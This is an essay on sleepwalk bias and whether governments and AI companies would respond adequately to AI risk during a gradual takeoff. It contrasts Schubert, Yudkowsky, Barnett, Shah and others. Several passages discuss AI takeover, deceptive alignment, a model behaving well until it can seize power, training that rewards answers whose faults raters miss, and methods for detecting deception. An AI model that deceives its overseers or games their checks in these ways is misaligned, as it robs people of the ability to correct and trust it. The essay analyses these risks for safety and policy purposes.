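# Sleepwalk bias and how institutions respond to AI risk when progress is gradual

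## What is sleepwalk bias, and why does it matter for slow AI progress?

Sleepwalk bias is the tendency, when making predictions, to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they can see coming. The term comes from *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a short 2016 blog post by the philosopher Stefan Schubert, who thought forecasters too often pictured humanity sleepwalking into catastrophe.

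The idea has since become part of an argument about artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that AI systems much more capable than people could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. These researchers, and the funders and advocates who share their fear, make up the AI risk community. How worried they should be depends partly on the technology and partly on how governments, regulators and AI companies respond as the danger becomes visible. If AI improves gradually and in public, those institutions will have years to act. People disagree about whether they would use that time well, and whether they would do so without pressure from the AI risk community.

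One of Schubert's examples is Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution. Others are later forecasts of environmental disasters and crippling resource shortages, and the widespread expectation in the 1990s that computers that stored the year as two digits would fail when 1999 gave way to 2000 (the "Y2K" problem). Schubert thinks that most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe, but that people prevented it through determined and ingenious work that the forecasters hadn't accounted for.

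He gives two causes for the error. One is that extrapolating a trend is easier than modeling how people will react to it. Anyone can divide the world's known oil by the amount it burns each year to predict when the oil will run out. Most people stop there, but a better forecast also has to estimate what drillers, car makers and governments will do as the price rises.

The other cause is that people confuse pure predictions, which are what the speaker would bet on after accounting for people's reactions, with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts. Schubert thinks people slide between the two, often without noticing, so a reasonable warning gets passed on as an unreasonably gloomy prediction. Speakers may also have a motive for confusing them. A warning that disaster will follow if nobody acts doesn't frighten people much, because everyone knows that somebody will do something. A flat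 prediction of disaster is more frightening, and that fear may prevent the disaster.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

Suppose a city lies below an old dam that has a 60 percent chance of failing in the next ten years if nobody repairs it. Engineers publish an estimate of the risk, and the higher the estimate, the more the city spends on repairs. If each percentage point in the estimate leads to repairs that lower the true risk by half a point, the true risk is 60 percent minus half the estimate.

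| Published risk | True risk after the city reacts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 55% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

Suppose a city faces a 60 percent risk of disaster without repairs, and publishing a forecast prompts repairs that lower the risk by half the forecast figure. If engineers publish 60 percent, their warning is correct but their prediction is poor, because the repairs cut the risk to 30 percent. If they publish 10 percent, the risk is still 55 percent. Only a forecast of 40 percent remains accurate after publication, since *p* = 60 − *p*/2 gives *p* = 40. An engineer who cared only about saving the city, not about accuracy, would publish 100 percent. Schubert suspects this kind of motive. Sleepwalk bias is the mistake of someone who reads the 60 percent warning and bets on it, ignoring the repairs it will prompt.

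*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay in the newsletter *Unfolding Atlas*, describes the same loop and calls it a paradox. A reader commented that it usually isn't one. As long as the true risk varies smoothly with the published number, at least one number stays accurate after it is published, like the 40 percent above. Such a number may not exist if the reaction jumps. Suppose the city repairs the dam only when the published risk reaches 50 percent, and the repairs cut the true risk to 10 percent. Then no published figure is accurate, because any figure of 50 or more leads to a risk of 10 percent, and any lower figure leaves it at 60. Political responses can jump in the same way, because a legislature either passes a law or doesn't.

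To counter sleepwalk bias, the essay recommends publishing conditional predictions, one for a world that does nothing and others for worlds that respond to various degrees. Its example is climate scientists, who it says often sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers. Including the expected emissions cuts in their public forecasts might reduce the worry that drives those cuts. The essay also suggests that some of the wide spread in estimates of AI risk comes from unstated assumptions, with one expert assuming heavy investment in safety and strict regulation and another assuming neither. That's plausible, though the essay doesn't measure how much of the spread this explains.

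### A reason to worry less, other things equal

Schubert argues that if the bias is common, people who study existential risks (those that threaten to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) may well share it. That would give them a *pro tanto* reason to worry less, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He isn't sure that they do share it, because they have thought about these matters a great deal and may have corrected for the bias or even overcorrected. He also doesn't want anyone to cut back on prevention because of it, given the stakes and how few people were working on the problem when he wrote. Optimistic predictions can also defeat themselves, as would happen to the engineers who published 10 percent.

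Scott Adams, the creator of *Dilbert*, went much further, as a commenter under Schubert's post pointed out. Adams's "law of slow moving disasters" holds that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow disaster it can see coming. As evidence, he said that the world hadn't starved as Thomas Malthus feared, fought a nuclear war, or run out of oil, and that debt hadn't wrecked the American economy. Other commenters disputed these examples. The annual deficit had shrunk, but the debt was still growing. Malthus had said that food would run out if population grew without limit, which it hasn't. And the Cold War ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly fell apart, after several near-launches of nuclear weapons, which makes it a weak example of humanity finding a way to avoid disaster.

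One commenter questioned how many of these were real disasters, a doubt that also applies to Schubert's examples. If a danger was never serious, its failure to arrive isn't evidence of how well people respond.

A single slow, visible disaster that nobody averted would refute Adams's claim, and another commenter proposed climate change as an example. Schubert's claim is that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens on average, so a handful of cases can neither refute nor establish it. The same commenter noted that a proper test would require a representative sample of past predictions and warnings, with a record of how each turned out. Nobody in the thread had such a sample, and the commenter thought it would be hard to collect.

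The counterexamples commenters supplied are still useful. Diplomats in 1914 failed to stop a European crisis from becoming a world war, though they had more than a month, and the crew of the *Titanic* failed to fill the lifeboats properly, though they had over two and a half hours. Schubert answered that such disasters show that people sometimes sleepwalk, which he never denied. Evidence of the opposite bias would be cases where people wrongly predicted that somebody would act. The closest example is the 2008 financial crisis, in which, by the commenter's account, traders took reckless risks because they assumed that the monetary authorities had the business cycle under control.

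### When sleepwalking is likely

The comments led Schubert to add a list to the post on April 24, 2016. He thought that people were more likely to sleepwalk when one or more of these conditions held:

1. The catastrophe comes too fast for anyone to react.
2. It's unclear whether the catastrophe will happen at all, or the people who could stop it can't easily observe it. He gave the financial crisis as an example and, with a "possibly," artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.
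3. People can see the danger, but it isn't vivid enough, especially to voters, to displace more immediate concerns. Climate change is his example.
4. Conflict stands in the way, as in 1914, or each party hopes to free-ride on the efforts of the others, as with climate change.
5. The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

Speed, uncertainty and, to some extent, lack of vividness affect whether people notice the danger in time, while conflict and technical difficulty affect whether they can do anything about it. Schubert guessed that forecasters expect a similar amount of sleepwalking in every case, which makes them too pessimistic about most dangers and too optimistic about a few. It's therefore better to model the likely response to each risk separately than to rely on a general faith in human ingenuity.

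### Slow takeoff and civilizational inadequacy

For AI, much depends on the speed of the "takeoff," the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. AI Impacts, a research group, compares two definitions. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent for the world economy lately, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would feel like an upheaval. A broader definition is more useful for studying how institutions respond.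 In this sense, a slow takeoff is one in which AI systems grow more powerful over years and have large visible effects before they could threaten humanity.

Output can be a poor guide to what people can see. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on this definition, splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. As an invented example, suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of the whole and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3 percent. Total output rises by about 4 percent in the first year, 12 percent in the second, 80 percent in the third and over 400 percent in the fourth. This world fails Christiano's test because output doubles in one year without first doubling over four years. But anyone who watched the AI systems instead of the growth statistics would have had three years of clear, steady warning.

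Civilizational inadequacy is the claim that societies often leave important, solvable problems unsolved because nobody able to fix them has the incentive or the knowledge to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) illustrates it with the Bank of Japan, which in his view created too little money for years, at a cost he estimates in trillions of dollars. Eminent economists had published criticisms and the government had pressed the bank to change course, but the bank's governors received no bonus for making Japan richer, and nobody else controlled the money supply. In such a situation, he argues, it should not be surprising that professionals get things wrong. A commenter thought the example was weaker than it looked, since Japanese unemployment had never passed 5.6 percent and output per working-age adult grew by 1.4 percent a year between 1992 and 2007, not far behind 2.0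 percent in the United States. Even in Yudkowsky's account, the bank reversed itself after a prime minister had campaigned on the issue, so the example shows costly delay at least as much as permanent failure.

These two views barely disagree about a fast takeoff. If AI went from harmless to lethal in a week, Schubert's argument would give no reason for optimism, because the first exception he lists is a catastrophe too quick for anyone to react to. Someone who believes in civilizational inadequacy would expect failure too. The views differ more about gradual progress, which gives people time and lets them watch weaker systems misbehave before stronger ones exist. Someone who takes sleepwalk bias seriously will expect a large effort to follow. Someone persuaded by Yudkowsky will expect people to waste much of the time, because a longer warning doesn't by itself change anyone's incentives,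 and companies and countries would still be competing. Practicing on weaker systems may make the technical problem somewhat easier, but only if what researchers learn carries over to stronger ones.

Part of the disagreement is about speed. Commenting on Christiano's definition, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year and then everyone to die within seconds. Someone who believes that can be pessimistic about AI without holding any strong view about governments.

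### What would count as an adequate response

In 2023, Schubert responded to a list of ten reasons for expecting AGI to end in ruin, published by Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's. Schubert noticed that nine of the reasons concerned the nature of AI and only one concerned how society would respond. He wrote that this made the list a good warning but a less good prediction.

Bensinger's *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023) replied that the argument needs only weak assumptions about society. One is that if fifty large AI companies were able to use a dangerous AGI, at least one would. A panic followed by bans might give the world five more years, or even twenty, but it would still have to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Schubert answered that if ruin depends on society's response, and that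 response is uncertain, then ruin is uncertain too. Bensinger agreed that this uncertainty was one of his main reasons for hope, but he thought the necessary effort was so large and unprecedented that civilization probably wouldn't manage it.

His reply depends almost entirely on how hard the technical problem is, which no study of institutions can settle. But he is right that anyone who calls a response inadequate must first say what an adequate one would require.

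An adequate response to AI risk has to pass five tests. It has to begin with attention, meaning that ministers, regulators and company boards treat the loss of control over AI as a real danger. It needs expert capacity, because a government that can't hire people able to examine a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) has to take the developer's word for what the model can do. It also needs binding power, so that somebody can make a company change or withhold a model against its wishes. The conflict and free-riding that Schubert worries about should show up here, since voluntary promises are weakest when a competitor is about to overtake.

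The response must also arrive in time. Response lag is the time from the first visible sign of a danger to the day a measure against it takes effect. A ten-year lag might be tolerable for a food additive, but it could make a response to AI useless. The remaining test is aim, meaning whether the work goes to the hardest parts of the problem. A regulator could have money, experts, legal authority and good timing but focus entirely on offensive chatbot replies, while nobody worked out how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Bensinger would presumably reject most imaginable responses on this test alone.

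Even a response that passed all five might never have happened without the AI risk community. The unprompted response is the safety work that governments, regulators and companies would do without pressure or help from that community. Its size is a separate question that we can't answer by pointing to sleepwalk bias, because the efforts that pessimists forget to count include those of the people who raise the alarm. In the dam example, the repairs depend on the engineers' estimate, so the city has less reason to act if the engineers stay at home because they're confident that it will.

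Anyone deciding where to put money or a career most needs to know how much of society's response to AI risk would happen unprompted, because that determines replaceability, the share of a piece of work that others would have done anyway. For example, an advocate who drafts a testing rule that a ministry would have written a year later has only brought the rule forward by a year. Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 essay that society would respond to AI risk on a large scale. To the extent that it would do so unprompted, a good deal of safety work is replaceable. This is hard to check because the AI risk community was active throughout the years in which governments and companies began to respond, so nobody can observe how they would have responded without it. The available evidence is indirect: who proposed a measure, who staffed it, and whether similar measures appeared in places where the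 community had little presence.

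## Why might institutions deal with AI risk without being pushed?

Institutions might respond to AI risk on a large scale without being pushed, even if nobody had worried about human extinction beforehand, because fairly ordinary events could lead them to. Weak AI systems would fail publicly before strong ones exist, and the failures would cost companies money and frighten voters. Experts would work out what happened, developers would fix the causes as well as the symptoms, and governments would tighten the rules as AI came to matter more.

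Matthew Barnett complained in his 2023 essay that many stories about AI catastrophe leave all this out. They rest on what he called the "assumption of an inattentive humanity," that society will either miss the danger until too late or do little about it, unless the AI risk community pulls off something dramatic. One of his examples was a scenario by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which somebody uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert had commented that this seemed implausible. People understand oil spills, and one spill doesn't usually make them fear many more. They would worry much more about deaths caused by a new, poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year.

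Barnett thought the events of 2023 strengthened Schubert's point. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain held a summit, Congress held a hearing, and leading AI scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. Barnett attributed this response mainly to impressive new language models, not to any special push by people already worried about AI, although a group from the AI risk community did organize the scientists' statement.

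### Failures that come early and in the open

Barnett traced the assumption partly to an older picture of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement building an AI that could reprogram itself, and he expected the rest to take weeks or hours. If AI had stayed a hobby for academics and small labs until the last moment, nobody would have had much reason to regulate it. Barnett thought this scenario now looked very unlikely.

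Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had put more weight on gradual progress a few years earlier. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he guessed there was roughly a 90 percent chance that advanced AI wouldn't cause human extinction by working against people, even if longtermists did nothing more about it. (Longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future, and many work on AI risk for that reason.) His main argument was that gradually improving systems would fail in small ways before they could fail fatally, and that researchers would learn from the small failures.

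Shah's estimate of a 90 percent chance of safety covers only the danger from AI systems that pursue goals of their own against ours. It leaves out people who use AI to kill, and also a slow handover in which AI systems end up running the economy and people no longer have much say, which Shah thought "totally possible." The estimate also assumes that the AI safety field vanished in 2019 but its past work survived and conscientious AI researchers carried on. Shah gave the number before adjusting for other researchers' opinions, and he later said that on another day he might have answered 80 or 95 percent.

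He put the chance of doom much higher, at about 70 percent or perhaps more, if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. The two guesses are consistent only if he gave such a jump at most about a one-in-seven chance, because a one-in-seven chance of a 70 percent risk already accounts for the whole 10 percent. Someone who thinks a jump is likelier can accept the rest of his reasoning and still be far more worried.

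Organizations' caution about new tools is another reason to expect early warnings. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a technology like electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They argue that a system has to do well at unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal them, its owner will switch it off and have it redesigned, so it never gets to make important decisions.

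One of the optimists' own examples shows how much a developer can miss before release. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. This was partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis it was meant to predict. Use in hospitals did expose the fault, as the optimists would expect, but only after doctors had started to rely on the tool.

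An AI system that wanted power could get through this kind of probation by behaving well until it no longer had to. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem," though an important one, and note that developers have the advantage of being able to examine a model's insides. Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is also fairly optimistic. In an interview published in 2026 by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself and not for Google, he said he finds catastrophic misalignment plausible but doesn't expect it by default. Developers train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most, he said, which would more naturally teach a model to grab short-term rewards than to plan a takeover. He still expects people to see many of the problems in advance. But he sees a difficulty in that AI systems will at some point become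 strong enough to take over, and the safety methods that worked before that point will have to keep working after it.

Shah gives little weight to the good behavior of today's models, because people can still follow what those models are doing. He also thinks that a misaligned model could more easily cause trouble inside the company that built it, where it has many permissions, than outside. That weakens the case for expecting visible failures, because a failure inside a company won't alarm voters unless someone tells them about it.

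Progress may not stay gradual either. Shah expects AI to keep improving smoothly relative to the computing power and labor that go into it, but that progress could be very fast in calendar time once AI systems supply the labor. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, says Shah expects years, not months, between the first automation of AI research and a full "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Christiano sounds more alarmed. According to 80,000 Hours, he argued in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that capabilities would probably grow much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automated AI research. The same failures might happen in the same order, but with much less time between them.

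### Who pays, and who gets frightened

A company has more reason to prevent failures if it has to pay for them. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the field in safety and has done well commercially. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse safety results. Regulators took away its license, and it was about to shut down when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and it was too early to tell what they would cost. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety helped cause the commercial failures. Four companies are a small sample, though, and Cruise's failure was partly due to regulators rather than the market alone.

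Many people blame social media's recommendation algorithms for a long list of social ills, but researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms do. The companies therefore had little commercial reason to change them, and regulators were slow to step in. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation, where it's fairly easy to trace a crash to a faulty product, and others to resemble social media. An AI agent that wiped a customer's files would be in the first group, while a model that gave slightly bad advice to millions of people would probably be in the second.

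They also acknowledge that the argument fails if a careless company is powerful enough, because the company might "take down civilization with it" when it goes bankrupt. They propose stopping any company from becoming that powerful, which is itself a job for governments.

Shah argued in 2019 that developers don't need the threat of bankruptcy to fear extinction, since it would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He didn't accept the usual comparison with nuclear deterrence, in which each side needs to be able to hurt the other, because a runaway AI would also harm whoever built it. But this fear restrains only developers who believe their own system might be dangerous, and those who believe it least will be the most willing to go ahead.

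People's beliefs about the danger of AI can change without an accident. Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety, and Shah recalls that all but one named an advance in AI capabilities, such as the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Such advances can impress the public in the same way, provided companies keep releasing their best models soon after building them.

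Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made a broader version of the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025. He said that if the probability of an AI catastrophe was really high, all of humanity would at some point unite to prevent it, so the risk had "a self-modulating aspect." He had "a lot of faith in humanity rising up to meet that moment," though he still considered the underlying risk "actually pretty high," as the news site PPC Land reported in *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025).

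Pichai's argument is like the example of the city below the dam, which spends more on repairs when the engineers publish a higher risk. But people respond to the risk they believe in, which may not be the real one. If the true risk were 60 percent and almost everyone thought it was 5 percent, they would make only the effort that suits a 5 percent risk. Shah thinks that by far the biggest obstacle to a worldwide pause in AI development is that people don't agree that AI is going to take over. Pichai is also one of the people who would have to respond to the risk. Shah's team can advise against releasing a model, but Pichai can overrule it.

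### Explaining a failure and fixing its cause

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in 2022 that the speed of takeoff determines who does most of the safety research. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is today, so people who already fear an AI takeover have to do most of the work on alignment. In a slow takeoff, many parts of the problem appear first in commercial systems too weak to threaten anyone, so companies have their own reasons to work on them. The AI risk community can then look for the parts that companies neglect.

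By 2022, Shlegeris had changed his mind about some of the best-known proposals in AI alignment. One is to use AI systems to help people judge the answers of other AI systems. Another, called debate, has two systems argue against each other so that a person can judge between them. He had once thought only alignment specialists would think of these ideas, but he now expected companies to use the simple versions as a matter of course, since they'd already have capable systems that could help. He was less sure that they would develop the methods as far as possible.

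In 2019, Shah cited fairness research as a precedent for this kind of work. He said somebody had noticed that AI systems weren't particularly fair, and now there was "a ton of research into fairness." Companies didn't withdraw their systems in the meantime, and he thought that was right for society because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. This is decent evidence that researchers will work on a visible flaw without prompting from people who fear extinction, but weaker evidence that they'll fix it in time. Unfair systems could stay in use during the research because their harm, though real, left society able to correct them later.

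John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had a more basic objection to Shlegeris's argument. He thought that companies would fix only the problems they could see. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. Raters can mark down a bad answer only if they notice it's bad, so the method also rewards answers whose faults they miss. Wentworth argued that the danger of a takeover would therefore never become much more obvious than it already was, even in a slow takeoff.

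Shlegeris replied that once the public used such systems widely, people would find the faults fairly obvious. He thought most machine learning researchers already agreed that Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks in a way users somewhat disliked, and that they had learned this largely by using it. He added that small AI catastrophes would make the danger clearer still, and that more people worried about an AI takeover than five years earlier because they had seen AI do more impressive things.

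To Wentworth, the Facebook example showed the opposite. Users disliked the chase for clicks, so the company switched to a different measure. People can't easily tell when they're in an echo chamber, but they can see when others are, so Facebook came under pressure about that too. In his view, the harms that last are the ones nobody notices or traces to the news feed. Wentworth had no widely recognized example of such a harm. His theory predicts this, but it also makes the theory hard to test.

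They could both be right. Suppose a model has 80 visible flaws and 20 hidden ones, and its developer fixes 90 percent of the visible ones. That leaves 8 visible flaws and 20 hidden ones. The model is much better, as Shlegeris would expect, but the total number of flaws has fallen by only 72 percent, and 71 percent of those that remain are hidden. Anyone who judges the model by users' complaints will think it safer than it is, and after another round of the same repairs they will overestimate its safety by even more.

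The main question is whether deception would stay hidden. Shah said in 2019 that he couldn't really picture AI causing extinction without deceiving people, and that he'd be very surprised if nobody had caught a weaker system doing so first. One of his interviewers, Asya Bergal, raised the common worry that AI might fail in ways people don't recognize. Shah took this to mean that developers might mistake an attempt to deceive them for an ordinary malfunction in unfamiliar conditions. He found it strange to think a system could deliberately withhold information without anybody investigating why, but admitted he had no particular argument to rule it out. He also expected stronger systems to be easier to understand because they'd learn concepts that people use too, though he called this argument "a lot sketchier" than his first.

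Even when developers understand a failure, they may not fix its cause. Shah's optimism in 2019 depended on researchers correcting the underlying problem instead of patching the symptoms and redeploying the system. His 2026 account of Google DeepMind is less reassuring. A model such as Gemini has to meet about a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to speaking several languages, and a change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of the others. When a safety problem appears after release, the company therefore mostly leaves the model alone and adjusts filters outside it. Shah says the company cares about safety but can make only a few safety improvements at a time. Filters are quick and often sensible, but they don't change the model that produced the problem, and he concedes that they can't solve everything.

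A commenter on Shlegeris's argument worried that industry would produce little besides ad hoc patches. The commenter imagined a self-driving car that behaves reasonably most of the time because it has 1,001 of them, including a small built-in preference for looking at street signs. Almost none of those patches would help make a different kind of AI safe, so years of industrial safety work might produce very little that applies to AGI.

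Some developers plan beyond the latest failure. *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a post discussing the 2026 interview, quotes Shah as saying that his team often looks between three months and five years ahead. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he said that one reason he was a little more optimistic was that planes don't crash. Aviation shows that an industry can learn to run dangerous machines reliably. Shah also stressed in that interview that it isn't enough for somebody to know how to align AI, because the managers of AI companies also have to choose the right methods and their staff have to apply them properly.

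### Tighter rules, and badly made ones

Barnett expected governments to treat AI much as they had treated many earlier technologies, with broad safety rules that would become stricter as AI systems grew more powerful and the public grew more afraid of losing control. He expected regulators to address even deception, which many people in the AI risk community thought they would overlook. When he asked Oliver Habryka, a member of that community, which policies governments still wouldn't adopt, Habryka named any testing system that could withstand "deceptive alignment," in which a model only pretends to share its makers' aims.

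Barnett doubted this for three reasons. People think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts. AI will improve noticeably over years, so researchers will have time to demonstrate and study failures. People also naturally care about not being killed by AI. He put the chance at 60 to 90 percent that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. That deadline is still eight years away. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a realistic simulation, use a second model as a lie detector, or make the model "drunk" by altering its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and then question it.

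He didn't claim that any of these methods would catch every deception. If deception proved extremely hard to detect, he expected evidence of this to build up and regulators to adapt, partly because researchers would deliberately build deceptive models and show how easily they escaped detection. This is a reasonable answer to Wentworth, since such demonstrations would give regulators evidence that doesn't depend on users noticing anything. But it works only if the models researchers build resemble the ones companies might produce by accident.

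Barnett was much more worried about bad rules than about missing ones. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. Congress had paid attention to the issue but hadn't understood the technology well enough. The law made it illegal to get around the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people who didn't intend to infringe the copyright. Some critics say that it discouraged cryptography research around the world and so made computers less secure, while doing little to reduce piracy.

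Barnett expected AI rules roughly like those mainstream safety researchers would write if they were in charge, which fits awkwardly with his fear that legislators would rush through rules based on a mistaken idea of the risks. Both could happen in different areas, but rules against deception require an unusually good understanding of the technology, so they seem a likely place for the mistakes he feared. He also thought nobody was close to seriously addressing the problem of AI systems' values drifting gradually over the long term.

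Narayanan and Kapoor trust regulators more than any single sweeping law. They argue that companies competed unsafely in American steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation until regulation made them bear the costs of their poor safety. They want governments to prepare for many kinds of AI failure with early warning systems, mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and stronger cyber defenses. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a small group, because they think this would be impossible to enforce, and dangerous if it left everyone dependent on the same few models. Their analysis leaves out military AI, and they admit that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI for important tasks too quickly for regulators to keep up.

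The journalist Derek Thompson discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's essay "AI as Normal Technology" in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed with them that AI will affect jobs slowly, but disagreed about safety. He argued that AI systems develop dangerous abilities that even their makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some models. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026, in their newsletter of the same name as the essay, that such restrictions have significant drawbacks and quickly lose their effect, because rivals can match the leading models within months.

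The two believe that ordinary institutions can manage AI, but they also acknowledged that governments had so far been reluctant to invest in the preparations they recommend. They blamed this partly on "sclerosis in the federal government," and warned that policymakers who didn't make these investments would end up forced into the extraordinary measures the two oppose.

Shah puts little trust in companies' written commitments and would like outside experts to watch AI developers closely. When Wiblin suggested central banks as a model, Shah said it was almost exactly what he'd want. Most voters don't understand a bank's accounts, but they fear financial crises, so politicians pay for specialists who monitor the banks all the time. The crash of 2008 happened despite such specialists, so the model is no guarantee, but it does show how public fear can lead politicians to fund expertise that the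 public lacks.

Shah is less confident that governments could keep up if AI began to do most AI research. He thinks safety research would probably speed up too, if companies were willing to spend computing power on it, because it needs much the same skills as other AI research. Governing AI takes different skills, which AI systems might not have. Even if they did, Shah doubts that most people in government would want to use AI to speed up their own work. He says that finding a way around this is one of the two things he would work on if he had to change careers.

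## Why might institutions fail even with years of notice?

A government can see a danger coming for years and still do little, because seeing it doesn't give anyone the motive or the power to deal with it. Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. Decision-makers may gain little from getting a decision right. People who know something important may have no way to make the decision-makers believe it. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by acting alone.

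One of the book's examples concerns American infants who couldn't eat normally. Hospitals fed them intravenously with a formula whose fats damaged their livers, and some died, although a better formula was in use in Europe. The parents cared a great deal, but they didn't choose the formula. As an example of a wrong guess, Yudkowsky imagines an outsider concluding that American parents don't love their babies, since loving parents would demand a system that didn't kill them. In the same way, a feeble response to AI risk wouldn't prove that officials and executives don't mind dying.

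### Deciders who don't bear the cost

Suppose a company can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model now instead of testing it for another six months. Early release adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the world $5 trillion, which is an average loss of $50 billion, so the world would be better off if the company waited. But the company is worth $500 billion and can't lose more than that, so its own average loss is only $5 billion. Since that is less than the $10 billion it would earn, its directors could fully understand the risk and still release the model.

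Shah's reply, that extinction would be as bad for developers as for anyone else, applies only to the very worst disasters. Even then, an executive who accepts a 1 percent risk of dying for a great achievement, as some mountaineers do, imposes the same risk on eight billion people who never agreed to it.

Voters may also fail to reward elected officials for preventing harm. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes across about 3,100 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They adjusted for each county's usual leanings and the national mood each year, and checked whether the president's party gained votes where the government had spent more.

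Disaster relief won votes. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, won no detectable votes, even though each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, so the best unfunded project might save less. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

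Delay and small size don't seem to explain the result, because voters also failed to reward preparedness projects that were unusually large or that a president started and finished within one term. The form of the spending mattered more, as only relief paid directly to individuals won votes. Healy and Malhotra detected no gain from relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. AI safety seems unlikely to win votes by this standard, since preventing a catastrophe doesn't involve paying individual voters.

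The result only partly applies to AI. Because Healy and Malhotra compared counties within each election, they could see whether voters rewarded a president for new flood defenses in their county, but not whether the whole country would reward a president for a national safety law. Flood defenses also cost taxpayers money, whereas a rule that makes AI companies test their models mostly costs the companies. Voters who are afraid of AI may be happy with such a rule.

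Later research on disaster policy is more encouraging about voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that voters want preparedness more than legislators assume. This suggests that politicians are neglecting a cause that could win them votes, though it doesn't refute the earlier study, since people can favor something when asked and still vote on other issues. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a different study, which traced opposition to a lack of information about the benefits of preparedness rather than a lack of personal experience with disasters. If AI is similar, explaining what prevention would achieve might build more support than waiting for an accident.

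Officials sometimes prepare without an electoral reward. In 1995 the Federal Emergency Management Agency began to fund protection in places that hadn't recently had a disaster. Preparedness spending, excluding firefighting, rose from $1.11 per person in the three years before the 1996 election to $1.59 before the 2000 election. It then fell to $0.53 before the 2004 election, apparently because the government had turned its attention to terrorism. Grants to fire departments rose sharply after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and including firefighting brings the 2004 figure to $3.55. The government had become much more willing to prepare, but mainly for the kind of disaster that had just happened.

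### Knowledge that doesn't get through

Two AI companies might tell a minister their models are safe, one after a year of testing and the other after a weekend. If the minister can't tell which one tested for a year, the careful company has gained nothing from its work and may not repeat it.

Institutions may doubt warnings that come from AI companies. A company that calls its next model dangerous may be sincere, but it may also be advertising the model's power or hoping for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A policy adviser told them in mid-2025 that most members of Congress didn't seem to believe AI companies that openly said they were working on superintelligence, meaning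 AI far more capable than any person.

Outside experts with access to the models can help, because a minister who distrusts a company may trust them. This was part of Barnett's case for optimism. However, outside experts can help only if they see enough to judge and don't depend on the company's goodwill.

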